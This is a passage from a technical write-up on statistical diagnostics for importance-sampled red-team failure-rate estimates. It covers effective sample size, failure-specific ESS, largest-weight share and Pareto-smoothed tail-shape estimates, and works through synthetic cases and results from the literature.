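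In case B, deployment draws from N(0,1), the search draws from N(3,1), and the system fails above 3. The average squared weight under q is e⁹, or about 8,100, so the population ESS of 1,000 draws is 1,000 × e⁻⁹ ≈ 0.12, equivalent to less than one direct draw. Yet the ordinary estimate of the failure probability has a relative standard error of only 5.8%. Direct sampling would need about 218,000 draws to match that precision.

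The enormous weights belong to draws far below 3, where f is 0, so they add nothing to the ordinary estimate. Weights on failures never exceed 0.011.

An effective sample size of 0.12 is badly wrong even for the self-normalised estimate of the failure rate. By Kong's original definition, 1,000 draws are equivalent to about 91 direct draws for this estimate. The error comes from the approximation that removes f from the variance formula. In case B, it replaces E_p[w(f − μ)²], which is 0.015, with 10.9. The approximation drops a covariance of about −10.9, which would cancel almost all of the term it keeps. This covariance is so large because (f − μ)² is close to 1 for failures, which have tiny weights, and nearly 0 for everything else.

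For other quantities, the formula can overstate the ESS. It always did so when Elvira and colleagues estimated the mean of x using the same kind of normal distributions, with search means from 0 to 3, and the error grew as the distributions moved apart. At a search mean of 3, the formula gives 1,000 draws an ESS of 0.12 for both the mean and the failure rate. Based on the large-sample variance, the draws are worth only about 0.012 direct draws for estimating the mean, while the same weights have an ESS of 91 for the failure rate.

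Testers never observe 0.12 either, because the sample formula cannot return less than 1. Half of the average squared weight in case B comes from x below −3, where about one search draw in a billion falls. The lowest of 1,000 draws is usually near −0.2, and the sample ESS is typically around 10. A tester who applied the 1% rule would accept some of these searches and reject others, depending on where the lowest few draws fell.

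### Failure-specific effective sample size

The obvious repair is to put f back. Elvira and colleagues suggest computing ESS on the weight multiplied by the size of the function, which for a failure rate means

ESS_f = (Σᵢ wᵢfᵢ)² / Σᵢ (wᵢfᵢ)²,

where fᵢ is the observed outcome of draw i, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Only failures contribute. If they all have the same weight, ESS_f is simply the number of failures.

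This quantity has an exact relation to the usual standard error. The estimated variance of the ordinary estimate, divided by the square of the estimate, is

1/ESS_f − 1/n.

Case B has an ESS_f of 228 in the population, which gives √(1/228 − 1/1,000) = 5.8%. The search's roughly 500 failures have unequal weights, so they are equivalent to 228 equally weighted failures.

For the self-normalised estimate of a rare failure rate, the same algebra gives a relative variance of approximately

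1/ESS_f + 1/ESS.

The first term is the noise from the failures, and the second is the noise in the total weight. The general ESS is therefore relevant to a rare failure rate only if the tester normalises the weights.

| 1,000 draws, true weights | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| ESS | 123 | 0.12 |
| Failure-specific ESS | 28 | 228 |
| Relative standard error, ordinary estimate | 19% | 5.8% |
| Relative standard error, self-normalised estimate | 21% | 285% |

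These are population values. In case A, the general ESS is too optimistic. The search finds only about 3 borderline failures, so chance variation in their number greatly affects the estimate. But their weights are too small to affect the ESS, which is dominated by routine prompts.

Chen and Choe (2017), in *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models*, compared the two diagnostics experimentally. They studied simulators whose output is random even for a fixed input, as a language model's response is for a fixed prompt. In one example, both the input and the output followed exponential distributions, and the task was to estimate the probability that the output exceeds a threshold. They tested three methods, each of which used part of its 1,000 runs to learn which inputs tend to produce large outputs, then sampled inputs for the remaining runs accordingly. The first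 method fitted a model of the correct form, the second fitted a model of the wrong form, and the third used a flexible kernel regression.

Over 10,000 repetitions, the correctly specified method always gave good estimates, although its general ESS could fall close to 1. The kernel method sometimes failed badly and produced probability estimates greater than 1. When its function-specific ESS was close to 1, its estimates tended to be far from the truth. Function-specific ESS was therefore a better warning of bad estimates than general ESS in this experiment. However, the probability being estimated was 0.5 and the weights were exact, so the result is weaker evidence about rare failures and does not cover estimated weights.

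Owen's project example shows that an estimate of a rare event can be precise even when the general ESS is modest. He eventually lengthened only the four tasks that determine the finishing date and raised the number of draws to 200,000. The estimated probability was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, with a relative standard error of about 1%. The general ESS was only 7,470, but the variance was about 1,200 times lower than under direct sampling, so the sample was equivalent to about 240 million direct draws.

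### Why normalising fails in case B

The 285% in the table comes almost entirely from the total weight, which depends heavily on the one or two draws below 0. In a typical run of 1,000 draws, the weights add up to roughly 700 instead of 1,000, and the self-normalised estimate is about 0.002 when the true rate is 0.00135. Occasionally one very low draw makes the total far too large and the estimate much too small.

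With a sample ESS of around 10 and an ESS_f of about 228, the formula would give a tester a relative standard error of about a third, not 285%. This is because the search almost never makes the draws that would reveal the real variance.

A better search would reduce the error of the self-normalised estimate, but only to a limit. Owen shows that the estimate's large-sample standard deviation per draw is at least the average of |f − μ| under p. For a failure rate this average is 2μ(1 − μ), so with 1,000 draws the relative standard error is at least about 6.3%. The ordinary estimate has no such lower bound when failure depends only on the case. In case B its relative standard error is 5.8%, which is lower than any search could achieve with normalisation.

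### Dependent and de-duplicated draws

All these variance formulas assume independent draws from one distribution. Elvira and colleagues point out that analysts mostly use ESS in algorithms that violate this assumption by adapting or by drawing from several distributions. The resulting ESS estimate can be too high or too low. In one of their experiments, the algorithm took a fixed number of draws from each of three distributions, which together matched the target exactly. Fixing the number of draws from each distribution is more precise than leaving it to chance, and the true ESS was about seven times the formula's value.

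Red teams are more likely to err in the opposite direction, because an attacker who finds a promising prompt tries many variants of it. If the outcomes within a campaign of m equally weighted attempts have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the attempts were independent. For 100 attempts and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 10.9. The ESS formula uses only the weights, so it gives the same number whether or not the attempts are independent. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) corrects its error estimates for correlated draws by including the sampler's relative efficiency as a factor. A red team could do the same if it had enough separate campaigns to estimate the correlation.

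Some algorithms resample, drawing a new sample from the old one with probabilities proportional to the weights and then setting all the weights equal. Elvira and colleagues note that ESS then equals n, even if all n draws are copies of a single draw.

Removing the copies is not a safe remedy. Suppose 40 of the 120 hostile failures in case A are copies of one prompt, and the team keeps only one. The other 39 contributed 0.65 to a weighted count of 2.9, so the estimated failure rate falls by about a fifth. The ESS hardly changes, from 123.0 to 122.9, because those 39 copies had less than a thousandth of the total weight.

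The estimate falls because the weight p/q assumes that a prompt appears in proportion to q. After de-duplication, it appears at most once, with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The team can either multiply each distinct prompt's weight by its original number of copies or sum p(x)f(x)/(1 − (1 − q(x))ⁿ) over the distinct prompts, without dividing by n. Keeping the counts is more practical because the sum requires q for individual prompts, which is rarely available.

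Near-copies are harder to handle because the prompts may all differ. In *Beyond Effective Sample Size*, Mousavi and Elvira (2026) suggest counting the effective number of proposals, which are the distributions an adaptive algorithm draws from. For each draw, they divide the total weight near it by the part that comes from its own proposal. A ratio near 1 means that the proposal covers a region the others largely miss, and a larger ratio means that it duplicates others.

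One test of the effective number of proposals used a target with five separate peaks. With one proposal on each peak, ESS was 79% of the draws and the effective number was 5.0. With all five proposals on the same peak, ESS was still 73%, but the effective number fell to 1.0. For a red team, the proposals could be separate teams or attack strategies, though someone would have to choose a measure of similarity between prompts. The effective number describes only the regions that the search reached. Six proposals on two of the five peaks gave an effective number of 2.0, from which a tester could not tell that three more peaks existed.

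### Judging the sample by the sample

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) argue in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that a diagnostic is unlikely to work if it depends on the accuracy of an importance-sampling estimate. Their objection applies to ESS, which equals n divided by Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ when the weights average 1. This ratio is the self-normalised estimate of E_p[w], the average weight in deployment. In case B, that average depends on the region around x = −3 and is much harder to estimate than the failure rate.

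They prove a version of this for the estimated variance of the ordinary estimate. For any tolerance ε, there is a sample size, depending only on ε, at which the estimated variance is below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε, even though the sample size needed can be arbitrarily large. For ε = 0.1, their upper bound on the first sample size is about 2 × 10³⁰³, so the theorem shows a flaw in principle but is little guide to practical sample sizes.

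In a more practical example from their paper, they drew from a binomial distribution with 100 trials and success probability 0.5 to estimate the average of the constant 1 under one with success probability 0.7. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small up to a million draws, but this was misleading, as they could tell by computing the actual error from the known answer of 1. They suspect that self-normalised diagnostics such as ESS have the same problem, but have no proof. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* treats ESS as unreliable when the tail shape k̂ exceeds 1/2, because ESS relies on the variance of the weights.

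The failure-specific version, ESS_f, has the same problem because it contains the same information as the estimated variance relative to the estimate. It is highest in the searches that miss the most influential failures. In case A, a search of 1,000 attempts has about a 5% chance of finding no borderline failures. The sample then contains roughly 120 hostile failures with equal weights, so ESS_f rises from 28 to 120. The estimate is 0.0020, with a 95% interval of about 0.0017 to 0.0023, but the true rate is 0.0029.

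### How many draws are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis also derive the required sample size from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log w under the target. Call it L. Their rule is that about e^L draws are necessary and sufficient, provided that log w stays close to its average under p. More exactly, with n = exp(L + t) draws, the average absolute error of the ordinary estimate is at most

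√(E_p[f²]) · (e^(−t/4) + 2√P_p(log w > L + t/2)).

With n = exp(L − t) draws, the average weight in the sample is likely to be well below 1. This lower limit on the sample size applies to the worst-case function, which is the constant 1.

In case B, L is 4.5, so the rule gives about 90 draws. But log w has a standard deviation of 3 under p, and moving one standard deviation either way gives a range of about 4.5 to 1,800 draws. A search of 1,000 draws lies within that range, which is consistent with the typical weight total being 700 instead of 1,000. Owen calculates that the theorem for the self-normalised estimate requires more than 6.55 × 10¹² × e^L draws for 95% confidence. Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to make their bounds tight, so the rule gives only an order of magnitude, which is not enough to plan an evaluation.

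Other rules use the average squared weight. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that accuracy is guaranteed for all bounded functions when n is much larger than this average, or equivalently, when the population ESS is much larger than 1. This rule would require far more than 8,100 draws in case B. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) explains that KL rules and squared-weight rules differ because the necessary number of draws depends on the class of functions that the sample must estimate well, and the two rules apply to different classes.

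Both classes are too broad for a tester who wants one failure rate. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a separate theorem for rare events, with error measured relative to the event's probability. The required sample size is e to the power of the KL divergence from q to the target restricted to the event. Restricting case B's target to failures gives a divergence of about 1.26 and a size of about 3.5 draws, with a much smaller allowance for fluctuations. A few hundred draws are therefore ample for the ordinary estimate, which agrees with its failure-specific ESS.

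None of these sizes can be used to check a real search, because computing the divergence requires knowing p and q. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge this and expect sample-based estimates of the divergence to be as unreliable as the estimated variance.

### The largest-weight share

As an alternative, they propose computing the largest weight's share of the sum of the weights and averaging it over repeated searches of the same size, and they suggest a threshold such as 0.01. The share always lies between 0 and 1, so its average is easy to estimate by simulation. In the binomial example, they ran 500 simulated searches at each sample size, and the average share correctly showed that small samples were inadequate.

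If the largest weight in a sample makes up a share s of the total weight, the ESS lies between 1/s and 1/s². If s is 0.01, for example, the ESS is at least 100. Elvira and Martino list 1/s as an alternative to the usual ESS formula.

Red teams can seldom repeat a search hundreds of times, so they would have to use the largest weight's share from a single search. The share must also be calculated with the failure indicator, for the same reason as ESS. In case B, the largest weight is typically about a quarter of the total, which would lead them to reject an accurate ordinary estimate. When only failures are counted, the largest share is about 0.8%. In case A, each routine prompt has 0.9% of the total weight, which is below the threshold, but a single borderline failure makes up about 10% of the weighted failures.

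Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a small average share is necessary for accuracy, but construct a case where it is not sufficient. The search picks uniformly among N points, while the target puts just over half of its probability on one point and spreads the rest evenly over the others. Every weight is 1/2 until the search picks that one point. With 1,000 draws and N equal to a million, the share is almost always 0.001 and the ESS 1,000, the best possible values, even though the sample misses the point that holds over half of the target's probability.

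## The shape of the weight tail

Effective sample size and the largest-weight share describe only the weights that a search happened to draw. In case B, these almost never include the weights that would reveal the real variance. Tail-shape methods fit a curve to the largest weights in the sample and extrapolate from it to estimate how common even larger ones are. The curve comes from extreme value theory, which insurers and engineers use to estimate the chance of losses or loads beyond any on record.

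### The generalized Pareto distribution

Choose a cutoff u and record the excess y = w − u of every weight above it. In the 1970s, Pickands and also Balkema and de Haan proved that, for most familiar distributions of w, the excesses follow nearly the same family of curves once u is high enough. This family is the generalized Pareto distribution. The chance that an excess is greater than y is

(1 + ky/σ)^(−1/k),

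where σ is a scale and k is the tail shape. If k is negative, the tail ends at y = σ/|k|, so there is a largest possible weight. At k = 0 the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ). If k is positive, the chance falls like the power y^(−1/k), which is much slower. For large y, doubling the excess then divides the chance by 4 when k is 0.5, but only by 2 when k is 1.

The shape k determines which moments are finite. The average of y^j is the integral of j·y^(j−1) times the chance of exceeding y, and for large y this product behaves like y^(j−1−1/k). The integral is finite only if the exponent is below −1, which means j must be less than 1/k. The mean (j = 1) therefore requires k below 1, and the variance (j = 2) requires k below 1/2. True weights always have a finite mean, so their k cannot be above 1, but their variance may be infinite. If it is, the estimate still converges, but erratically,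 and the usual standard error is misleading because it is finite for any finite sample even though the true variance is not.

A pair of exponential distributions shows how a search produces a heavy tail. Suppose deployment draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the search from one with mean 1/θ, where θ is above 1. The weights then follow a Pareto distribution exactly, with k = 1 − 1/θ. If the search's mean is half the deployment mean, k is 0.5 and the variance of the weights is infinite. If the search's mean is a third of the deployment mean, k is 0.67.

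If the excesses over one cutoff are exactly generalized Pareto, the excesses over any higher cutoff have the same k and a different scale. Chen, Ye and Zhao (2017) say this property makes the distribution a natural model for tails. They define k with the opposite sign, so their heavy tails have a negative k. The excesses of real weights are only approximately generalized Pareto, so the estimate of k depends on the cutoff.

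### Testing for a finite variance

*Testing the assumptions behind importance sampling* (Koopman, Shephard and Creal, 2007) turned the condition on k into a statistical test. The econometrician John Geweke argued in 1989 that analysts should use importance sampling only when they know the variance is finite, but this is hard to prove in high-dimensional problems. Koopman and colleagues test the null hypothesis that k = 1/2, the borderline value, against the alternative that k is larger. They therefore presume that the variance is finite unless the weights provide evidence against it.

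Their three tests all use the log-likelihood of the n excesses above the cutoff:

−n log σ − (1 + 1/k) Σᵢ log(1 + kyᵢ/σ).

The likelihood-ratio test fits the distribution twice, once with k fixed at 1/2 and once with any k from 1/2 upward, and doubles the difference in log-likelihood. Under the null hypothesis this statistic is zero half of the time, and the test rejects at the 5% level when it exceeds about 2.7. The Wald test estimates k without constraint and divides k̂ − 1/2 by a standard error. The score test fits only σ, with k held at 1/2, and measures how steeply the log-likelihood rises as k increases from 1/2.

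The 2007 text uses the wrong standard error in the Wald test. In large samples, the standard error of k̂ is (1 + k)/√n, or 1.5/√n at the null value, but Koopman and colleagues use √3·σ̂/√n, which is the standard error of σ̂. Their statistic therefore depends on the units of the weights, and multiplying every weight by ten divides it by ten even though k̂ does not change. *Testing the assumptions behind the use of importance sampling* (Koopman and Shephard, 2003), an earlier version, uses √3/√n, which is close to the right value. In both versions, the score test divides by √(2n) where the same theory gives √n/1.5, so the score statistic is less than half as large as it should be. The likelihood-ratio test needs no standard error, so its results are the most reliable of the three.

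In their first simulation, the target was N(0,1) and the search distribution was a narrower normal with variance 1/(1 + ε). The variance of the weights is finite only for ε below 1, and the true k is ε/(1 + ε). The table shows how often the likelihood-ratio test rejected the hypothesis of finite variance in 10,000 repetitions of 100,000 draws each, for three cutoffs.

| True k | Largest 50% of weights | Largest 10% | Largest 1% |
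|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| 0.55 | 100% | 22% | 8% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 99% | 37% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A correct 5% test would reject about 5% of the time in the second row. This test rejects almost always when the tail sample contains half of the weights, because the weights near the middle of the distribution do not follow a Pareto curve. When the tail sample contains only 1% of the weights, the test fails to detect most samplers with a moderately infinite variance. The last cell also shows that the Wald test, with the same tail sample, rejected only 1% of the time because it used the wrong standard error. Koopman and colleagues chose these cutoffs by hand, and in their application they plotted k̂ against fifty cutoffs.

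That application was a stochastic volatility model, in which the size of daily price changes drifts randomly. Computing the probability of an observed price series requires averaging over every path the drift could have taken, which for 5,693 days of the S&P 500 index means averaging over 5,693 dimensions. The tests used 100,000 weights for each of two versions of the model. When the daily shocks were normal, the likelihood-ratio statistic for the largest 10,000 weights was 2,756, far above the rejection threshold of 2.7. When the shocks followed the heavier-tailed Student-t distribution, it was 0. On a subsample of only 818 days, the tests did not reject the normal version either.

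The parameter estimates for the normal version looked reasonable despite the infinite variance, though Koopman and colleagues still advised caution. Pitt, Tran and colleagues (2013), in *On the existence of moments for high dimensional importance sampling*, similarly found that a common sampler for a model of count data had infinite variance, yet in most settings did nearly as well as their corrected version. They derive whether the variance is finite from the formulas for the target and the search, rather than testing for it. For two normal distributions in one dimension, the search's variance must be more than half of the target's. Case B satisfies this easily, since both variances are 1, but its self-normalised estimate is still useless. A finite variance is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a usable estimate at a realistic sample size.

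In the blog post *checking for finite variance of importance samplers*, Xi'an (2014) finds nothing wrong with these tests but questions their practical value, because a plot of the running estimate or a few repeated runs should reveal the same instability. Koopman and colleagues also recommend plots, but found that some of the infinite variances in their simulations were hard to see in the plots. Repeated runs are less practical for a red team, because repeating its search takes more resources than repeating one in a simulation.

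### Pareto smoothing step by step

In the 2024 journal version of *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues use the fitted tail to repair the weights as well as judge them. The procedure for n weights is as follows.

1. Set M to the smaller of 0.2n and 3√n, rounded down, and take the M largest weights as the tail.
2. Use the next-largest weight as the cutoff u.
3. Fit k and σ to the M excesses.
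4. Pull the estimate of k towards 0.5 by replacing k̂ with (M·k̂ + 5)/(M + 10).
5. Replace the tail weights, in increasing order, with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution. The j-th of them becomes u + (σ/k)·[(1 − (j − ½)/M)^(−k) − 1].
6. Lower any new weight that is above the largest raw weight to that value.
7. Issue a warning if k̂ is above 1 − 1/log₁₀ n or above 0.7, whichever is smaller.

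With 1,000 draws, M is 94. The 20% rule applies up to 225 draws. Beyond that, the square-root rule applies, and the tail becomes a smaller share of the sample as n grows. The Pareto approximation then improves, while the fit still uses more weights. Vehtari and colleagues found that the exact rule made little difference. They use a longer tail for correlated draws from a Markov chain, because correlated weights contain less information about k.

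The fit in step 3 uses a method that Zhang and Stephens published in 2009. Let τ = k/σ. For any τ, the likelihood is highest when k equals the average of log(1 + τyᵢ), so only τ has to be searched for. Zhang and Stephens compute the likelihood at a grid of τ values, average τ over the grid with the likelihoods as weights, and put that average into the same formula to get k̂. Maximum likelihood would use the single best τ instead of the average. A weak prior based on the data determines the spacing of the grid. The method needs no manual tuning and has little bias.

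Step 4 matters mainly in small samples. With 100 draws, the tail has 20 weights, and a raw estimate of 1.0 becomes 0.83. With 1,000 draws, the same raw estimate becomes 0.95.

Step 5 keeps the draws in the same order, but the largest weight now depends on the whole tail instead of a single draw. This reduces the variance of the estimate but adds some bias. Truncation, which caps the largest weights, makes the same trade-off more crudely. The maximum in step 6 stops the fitted curve from creating weights larger than any in the sample, which is useful when the real weights have an upper limit.

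Vehtari and colleagues prove that the smoothed estimate converges to the right value and its variance goes to zero, even if the raw weights have infinite variance. The proof assumes that the weights have a continuous distribution and that k and σ are fixed, although in practice they are estimated.

### Where the thresholds come from

When k is between 1/2 and 1, the largest of n weights grows roughly in proportion to n^k, and smoothing acts much like a cap at that level. The standard deviation and the bias of the smoothed average then both shrink as n^(k−1), more slowly than the usual n^(−1/2). Setting n^(k−1) equal to 0.1, for an error of about 10%, gives the minimum sample size

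n = 10^(1/(1−k)).

| k | Minimum number of draws |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 316 |
| 0.7 | 2,154 |
| 0.8 | 100,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 billion |

Solving the same formula for k gives the limit in step 7, 1 − 1/log₁₀ n, which is 0.5 for 100 draws, 0.67 for 1,000 and 0.75 for 10,000. Vehtari and colleagues describe the 10% as an ad hoc choice that fits their experiments, and they offer the formula only as a guide to the order of magnitude. The 10% also refers to the average of the weights, and the relative error of an estimated rare failure rate can be much larger or smaller.

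For 100,000 draws the formula would allow a k̂ of 0.8, but the procedure still warns above 0.7 because of bias. The part of the Pareto tail beyond a cap contributes an amount proportional to n^(k−1)/(1 − k), and the factor 1/(1 − k) grows from 2 at k = 0.5 to 10 at k = 0.9. The standard deviation has no such factor. In the numerical work of Vehtari and colleagues, variance is the larger source of error below about 0.7 and bias is the larger source above it. The usual standard error measures only variance, so above 0.7 an estimate from a very large sample may be accurate, but a tester has no reliable way of knowing how accurate. More draws also help less there. At k = 0.7, halving the error takes about ten times as many draws, compared with four times under ordinary conditions.

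The estimate of k is too imprecise to treat the threshold as a sharp cutoff. The formula (1 + k)/√M gives a standard error of about 0.18 for a k of 0.7 estimated from 94 tail weights. With 1,000 draws, the true k could therefore be on either side of the threshold whether k̂ is 0.6 or 0.8.

### How k̂ performed in experiments

All of these experiments use exact weights. The simplest one tests the shape estimate on draws whose tail shape is known. The documentation of Stan, a programming language for statistical models, includes 4,000 simulated draws transformed to follow Student-t distributions with 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 degrees of freedom. A Student-t tail has a shape of 1 divided by the degrees of freedom, so the true shapes are 0.33, 0.40, 0.50, 0.67 and 1. The estimates were 0.33, 0.41, 0.52, 0.69 and 1.0.

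Vehtari and colleagues then tested whether k̂ predicts the accuracy of importance sampling. They used the pair of exponential distributions above, with θ from 1.3 to 10 and between 100 and 100,000 draws, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. Pareto-smoothed weights always gave a lower root mean square error than raw weights, and a lower one than truncated weights except at θ = 2 with intermediate sample sizes. The standard errors of the smoothed estimates were accurate up to a k of about 0.7 and too small beyond it.

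The same experiment shows that the tail shape depends on the quantity being estimated. At θ = 1.3, k̂ was 0.23 for the weights alone, 0.33 for the weights multiplied by x, and 0.46 for the weights multiplied by x². Larger values of x have larger weights here, so multiplying by x makes the tail heavier. In a failure search, cases with larger values of the estimated quantity usually have smaller weights.

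A second experiment used a normal target in D dimensions, with D from 1 to 1,024, and 10,000 draws from a Student-t distribution with 7 degrees of freedom and the same variance in each dimension. Because the Student-t has heavier tails than the target, the weights are bounded for every D, and their variance is always finite. But by 128 dimensions, only a few of the 10,000 draws had any noticeable weight. By 512, the error shrank only as about n^(−1/4), so halving it would take 16 times as many draws. As these problems worsened, k̂ rose from below zero in low dimensions to above 1 in the highest.

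The third test used real data on 105 proteins measured in 283 breast cancer tumours. For each protein, Vehtari and colleagues wanted to know how well a model fitted to all but one of the tumours would predict the one left out. Refitting every model without each tumour in turn would have taken 125 days, whereas reweighting 4,000 draws from each full model took less than a minute in total. k̂ was above 0.7 in 352 cases, a little over 1% of the total, when the model assumed normal errors, and in 53 when it assumed Student-t errors, which reduce the influence of outliers on the fit.

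They then refitted the models exactly to measure the real errors. The estimated standard errors were accurate when k̂ was below 0.7 but not when it was above. This is good evidence for the threshold, but it comes from a much easier setting than a failure search. Removing one of 283 tumours usually changes the fitted model very little, while a red team deliberately moves far from the deployment distribution.

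### High estimates for bounded weights

The Student-t search shows that k̂ can be high when the true k is negative. An upper bound on the weights affects a sample only if some draws come near it. In 1,024 dimensions the bound was about 2 × 10⁷⁷, and no search would ever find a weight of that size, so the sample behaves as if there were no bound. Vehtari and colleagues therefore interpret k̂ as a description of how the estimate behaves at the current sample size, not as an estimate of the tail's true limit.

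The estimate k̂ can change greatly with more draws. In one of their examples, the target was a Student-t distribution with 7 degrees of freedom, and the search distribution was a shifted and slightly narrower Student-t with 8. The weights have no upper bound because the target has slightly heavier tails, but over the range that 100,000 draws cover, they level off at about 40, as if they were bounded. k̂ fell from 0.64 with 100 draws to −0.28 with 100,000 because the larger sample included weights near that level.

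The same effect undermines a literal reading of the earlier tests. Koopman and Shephard (2003) used a normal distribution to approximate the posterior distribution of a success probability after 6 successes in 69 trials. The likelihood-ratio statistic, computed from the largest 1,000 of 10,000 weights, was 545, and they took this as evidence that the variance does not exist. But a probability lies between 0 and 1, and the weights are bounded over that range, so the variance is finite. The bound is more than 10⁷⁰, though, and the sampler was unreliable, as the test indicated.

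The weights in Case A are also bounded, but they take only the values 9, 0.3 and 0.0167. A search of 1,000 attempts usually includes at least 95 routine prompts with a weight of 9. The 94 tail weights and the cutoff then all equal 9, so every excess is zero. A tail shape cannot be fitted here because it applies only to weights that vary from case to case.

### Thin samples from thick tails

The opposite error, in which the observed tail looks thin although the true tail is thick, is more dangerous. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that someone could construct an example where this happens with high probability, citing Chatterjee and Diaconis's search over a million points, with its thousand equal weights. They regard such examples as artificial and say they have not seen the problem in their simulations or applications, except with very small samples.

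Koopman and colleagues had found a less artificial example in their second simulation. The target was a Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, and the proposal was a normal distribution fitted to its centre. The normal's tails are too thin, so for every ν the variance of the weights is infinite and the true k is 1, the highest possible value. With 100,000 draws and the largest 10% of the weights, the likelihood-ratio test rejected a finite variance every time for ν = 5, but only 6% of the time for ν = 20 and never for ν = 100.

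At ν = 100 the two distributions are almost identical except at distances that the search hardly ever reaches. In 100,000 draws, the most distant point is typically about 4.4 from the centre, and only about 3 in 100,000 cases from the target lie further out. This is harmless when estimating an average over the whole target, and a low k̂ is then a good practical guide. But if the system fails mainly in that region, a failure rate of 3 in 100,000 could be missing from the estimate entirely, with no sign of it in the shape of the tail.

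### The local shape in case B

Case B shows how far k̂ can be from the true k even when the weights are exact. The log weights are 4.5 − 3x with x drawn from N(3,1), so they are normal with mean −4.5 and standard deviation 3, and the weights are lognormal. All moments of a lognormal distribution are finite, so the true k is 0 and Case B meets the finite-variance criterion.

The tail reaches that limit extremely slowly. We can see how slowly by dividing the chance of exceeding a given weight by the probability density at that weight. For a generalized Pareto distribution, this ratio is σ + ky, a straight line with slope k. For any other distribution, the slope changes along the tail, and its value at a given weight is the local shape.

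Let s be the standard deviation of the log weights, and let z be the number of standard deviations by which the log of the cutoff is above their mean. For a normal distribution, let λ(z) be the density at z divided by the chance of exceeding z, known as the hazard. The ratio for a lognormal weight w is then s·w/λ(z), and differentiating it with respect to w gives

k(z) = (s + z)/λ(z) − 1.

With 1,000 draws, the tail is the largest 94 weights, or 9.4% of the sample. The cutoff is therefore at z = 1.32, where λ is 1.78. The local shape there is (3 + 1.32)/1.78 − 1 ≈ 1.4, which is above the largest k possible for true weights. As z grows, λ(z) approaches z, and the local shape falls roughly like s/z.

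| Draws | Share of weights in the tail | Local shape at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.4% | 1.42 |
| 10,000 | 3% | 1.15 |
| 100,000 | 0.95% | 0.99 |
| 1 million | 0.3% | 0.88 |
| 1 billion | 0.0095% | 0.70 |

The local shape at the cutoff reaches 0.5 only at around 2 × 10¹⁶ draws. A fitted k would not exactly match these values, because the fit uses the whole tail, not just its lower end. With 1,000 draws, the local shape falls from 1.4 at the cutoff to about 0.8 near the largest weight. Fitting the Pareto distribution to the exact lognormal tail above the cutoff gives a k of about 1.1, still well above the limit of 0.67.

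Vehtari and colleagues say that a k̂ above 1 means that the mean probably does not exist and that any estimate of it is invalid. In case B the mean exists and equals 1, but the warning is still correct for a sample of this size, in which the weights typically average about 0.7 and the self-normalised estimate has a relative standard error of 285%. With a million draws that error would fall to about 9%. A fit to the tail would still give a k of about 0.8, so k̂ would still be high enough to trigger a warning after the estimate had become usable.

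For 1,000 draws, the formula simplifies to k = 0.56s − 0.26. The local shape at the cutoff therefore depends only on s, the standard deviation of the log weights, and is below the limit of 0.67 when s is less than about 1.7. For two normal distributions with variance 1, s is the distance between their means, so a search whose mean is more than 1.7 from that of deployment is likely to produce a warning or a borderline result. The formula is also useful outside case B, because the log weight of a long response is a sum of many token-level terms, which is roughly normal if the terms are only weakly dependent. The standard deviation of this sum grows with the square root of the response's length, and the local shape rises as the standard deviation grows.

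### The tail of the failures

In case B, smoothing does not affect the ordinary estimate. It changes only the 94 largest weights, which belong to draws below about x = 1.7, while the ordinary estimate uses only the weights of draws above x = 3, where the system fails. Smoothing does change the total weight, and therefore the self-normalised estimate, but the maximum in step 6 limits this change. The fitted curve would typically give the draw with the largest weight a new weight of roughly 300, which the procedure then lowers to the largest raw weight, usually about 160.

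Vehtari and colleagues recommend computing a separate k̂ from the weight multiplied by the function being averaged. For a failure rate, that function is the failure indicator, which gives a failure-specific k̂. In case B the product never exceeds 0.011, and the local shape of its tail is about −0.3 at the cutoff and −1 at that bound. The failure-specific k̂ therefore does not indicate a problem, which is consistent with the ordinary estimate's standard error of 5.8%.

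For a self-normalised estimate, the numerator and the denominator each have a tail, and the heavier tail dominates the error. Vehtari and colleagues therefore use the larger of the two values of k̂. In case B the larger value is about 1.1, for the weights, so the warning still applies. They also advise against smoothing the two sets of products separately, because this noticeably increased the error in some of their experiments.

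A failure-specific k̂ needs more failures than there are places in the tail. If a search of 1,000 attempts finds only 40 failures, the other 54 products in the tail are zeros, and so is the cutoff. The fit then mixes failures with non-failures and has no clear meaning. A tester could shorten the tail to the 10 or 20 failures with the largest products, but at k = 0.5 the standard error of k̂ would then be about 0.3 to 0.5, too large to distinguish a safe tail from a dangerous one.

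## How errors in the weights change both diagnostics

Weight models commonly go wrong in five ways. Some make the weights more variable, and both the effective sample size (ESS) and the estimated tail shape k̂ give a warning. Others make the weights more even, so both diagnostics improve while the failure-rate estimate gets worse. Few experiments have computed either diagnostic on learned weights where the right answer was known, so the last column of the table gives the basis for each row.

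| Fault | ESS | k̂ | Failure-rate estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | Falls | Rises | Unbiased but less precise | Theorem for the variance, derivation for k̂ |
| Flattened weights | Rises | Falls | Moves towards the share of failures in the search | Derivation, plus one experiment with equal weights |
| Built-in upper limit | Cannot fall below a fixed floor | Falls | Depends on where the lost weight goes | Algebra and derivation |
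| Nearly separable samples | Falls if large weights are overestimated | Rises in the same case | Can be far too high or too low | Experiments on the weights, derivation for the diagnostics |
| Fitting and weighting the same cases | Can rise to 100% | Can fall | Can move towards the share of failures in the search | Experiments on overfitting, derivation for the diagnostics |

### Independent noise

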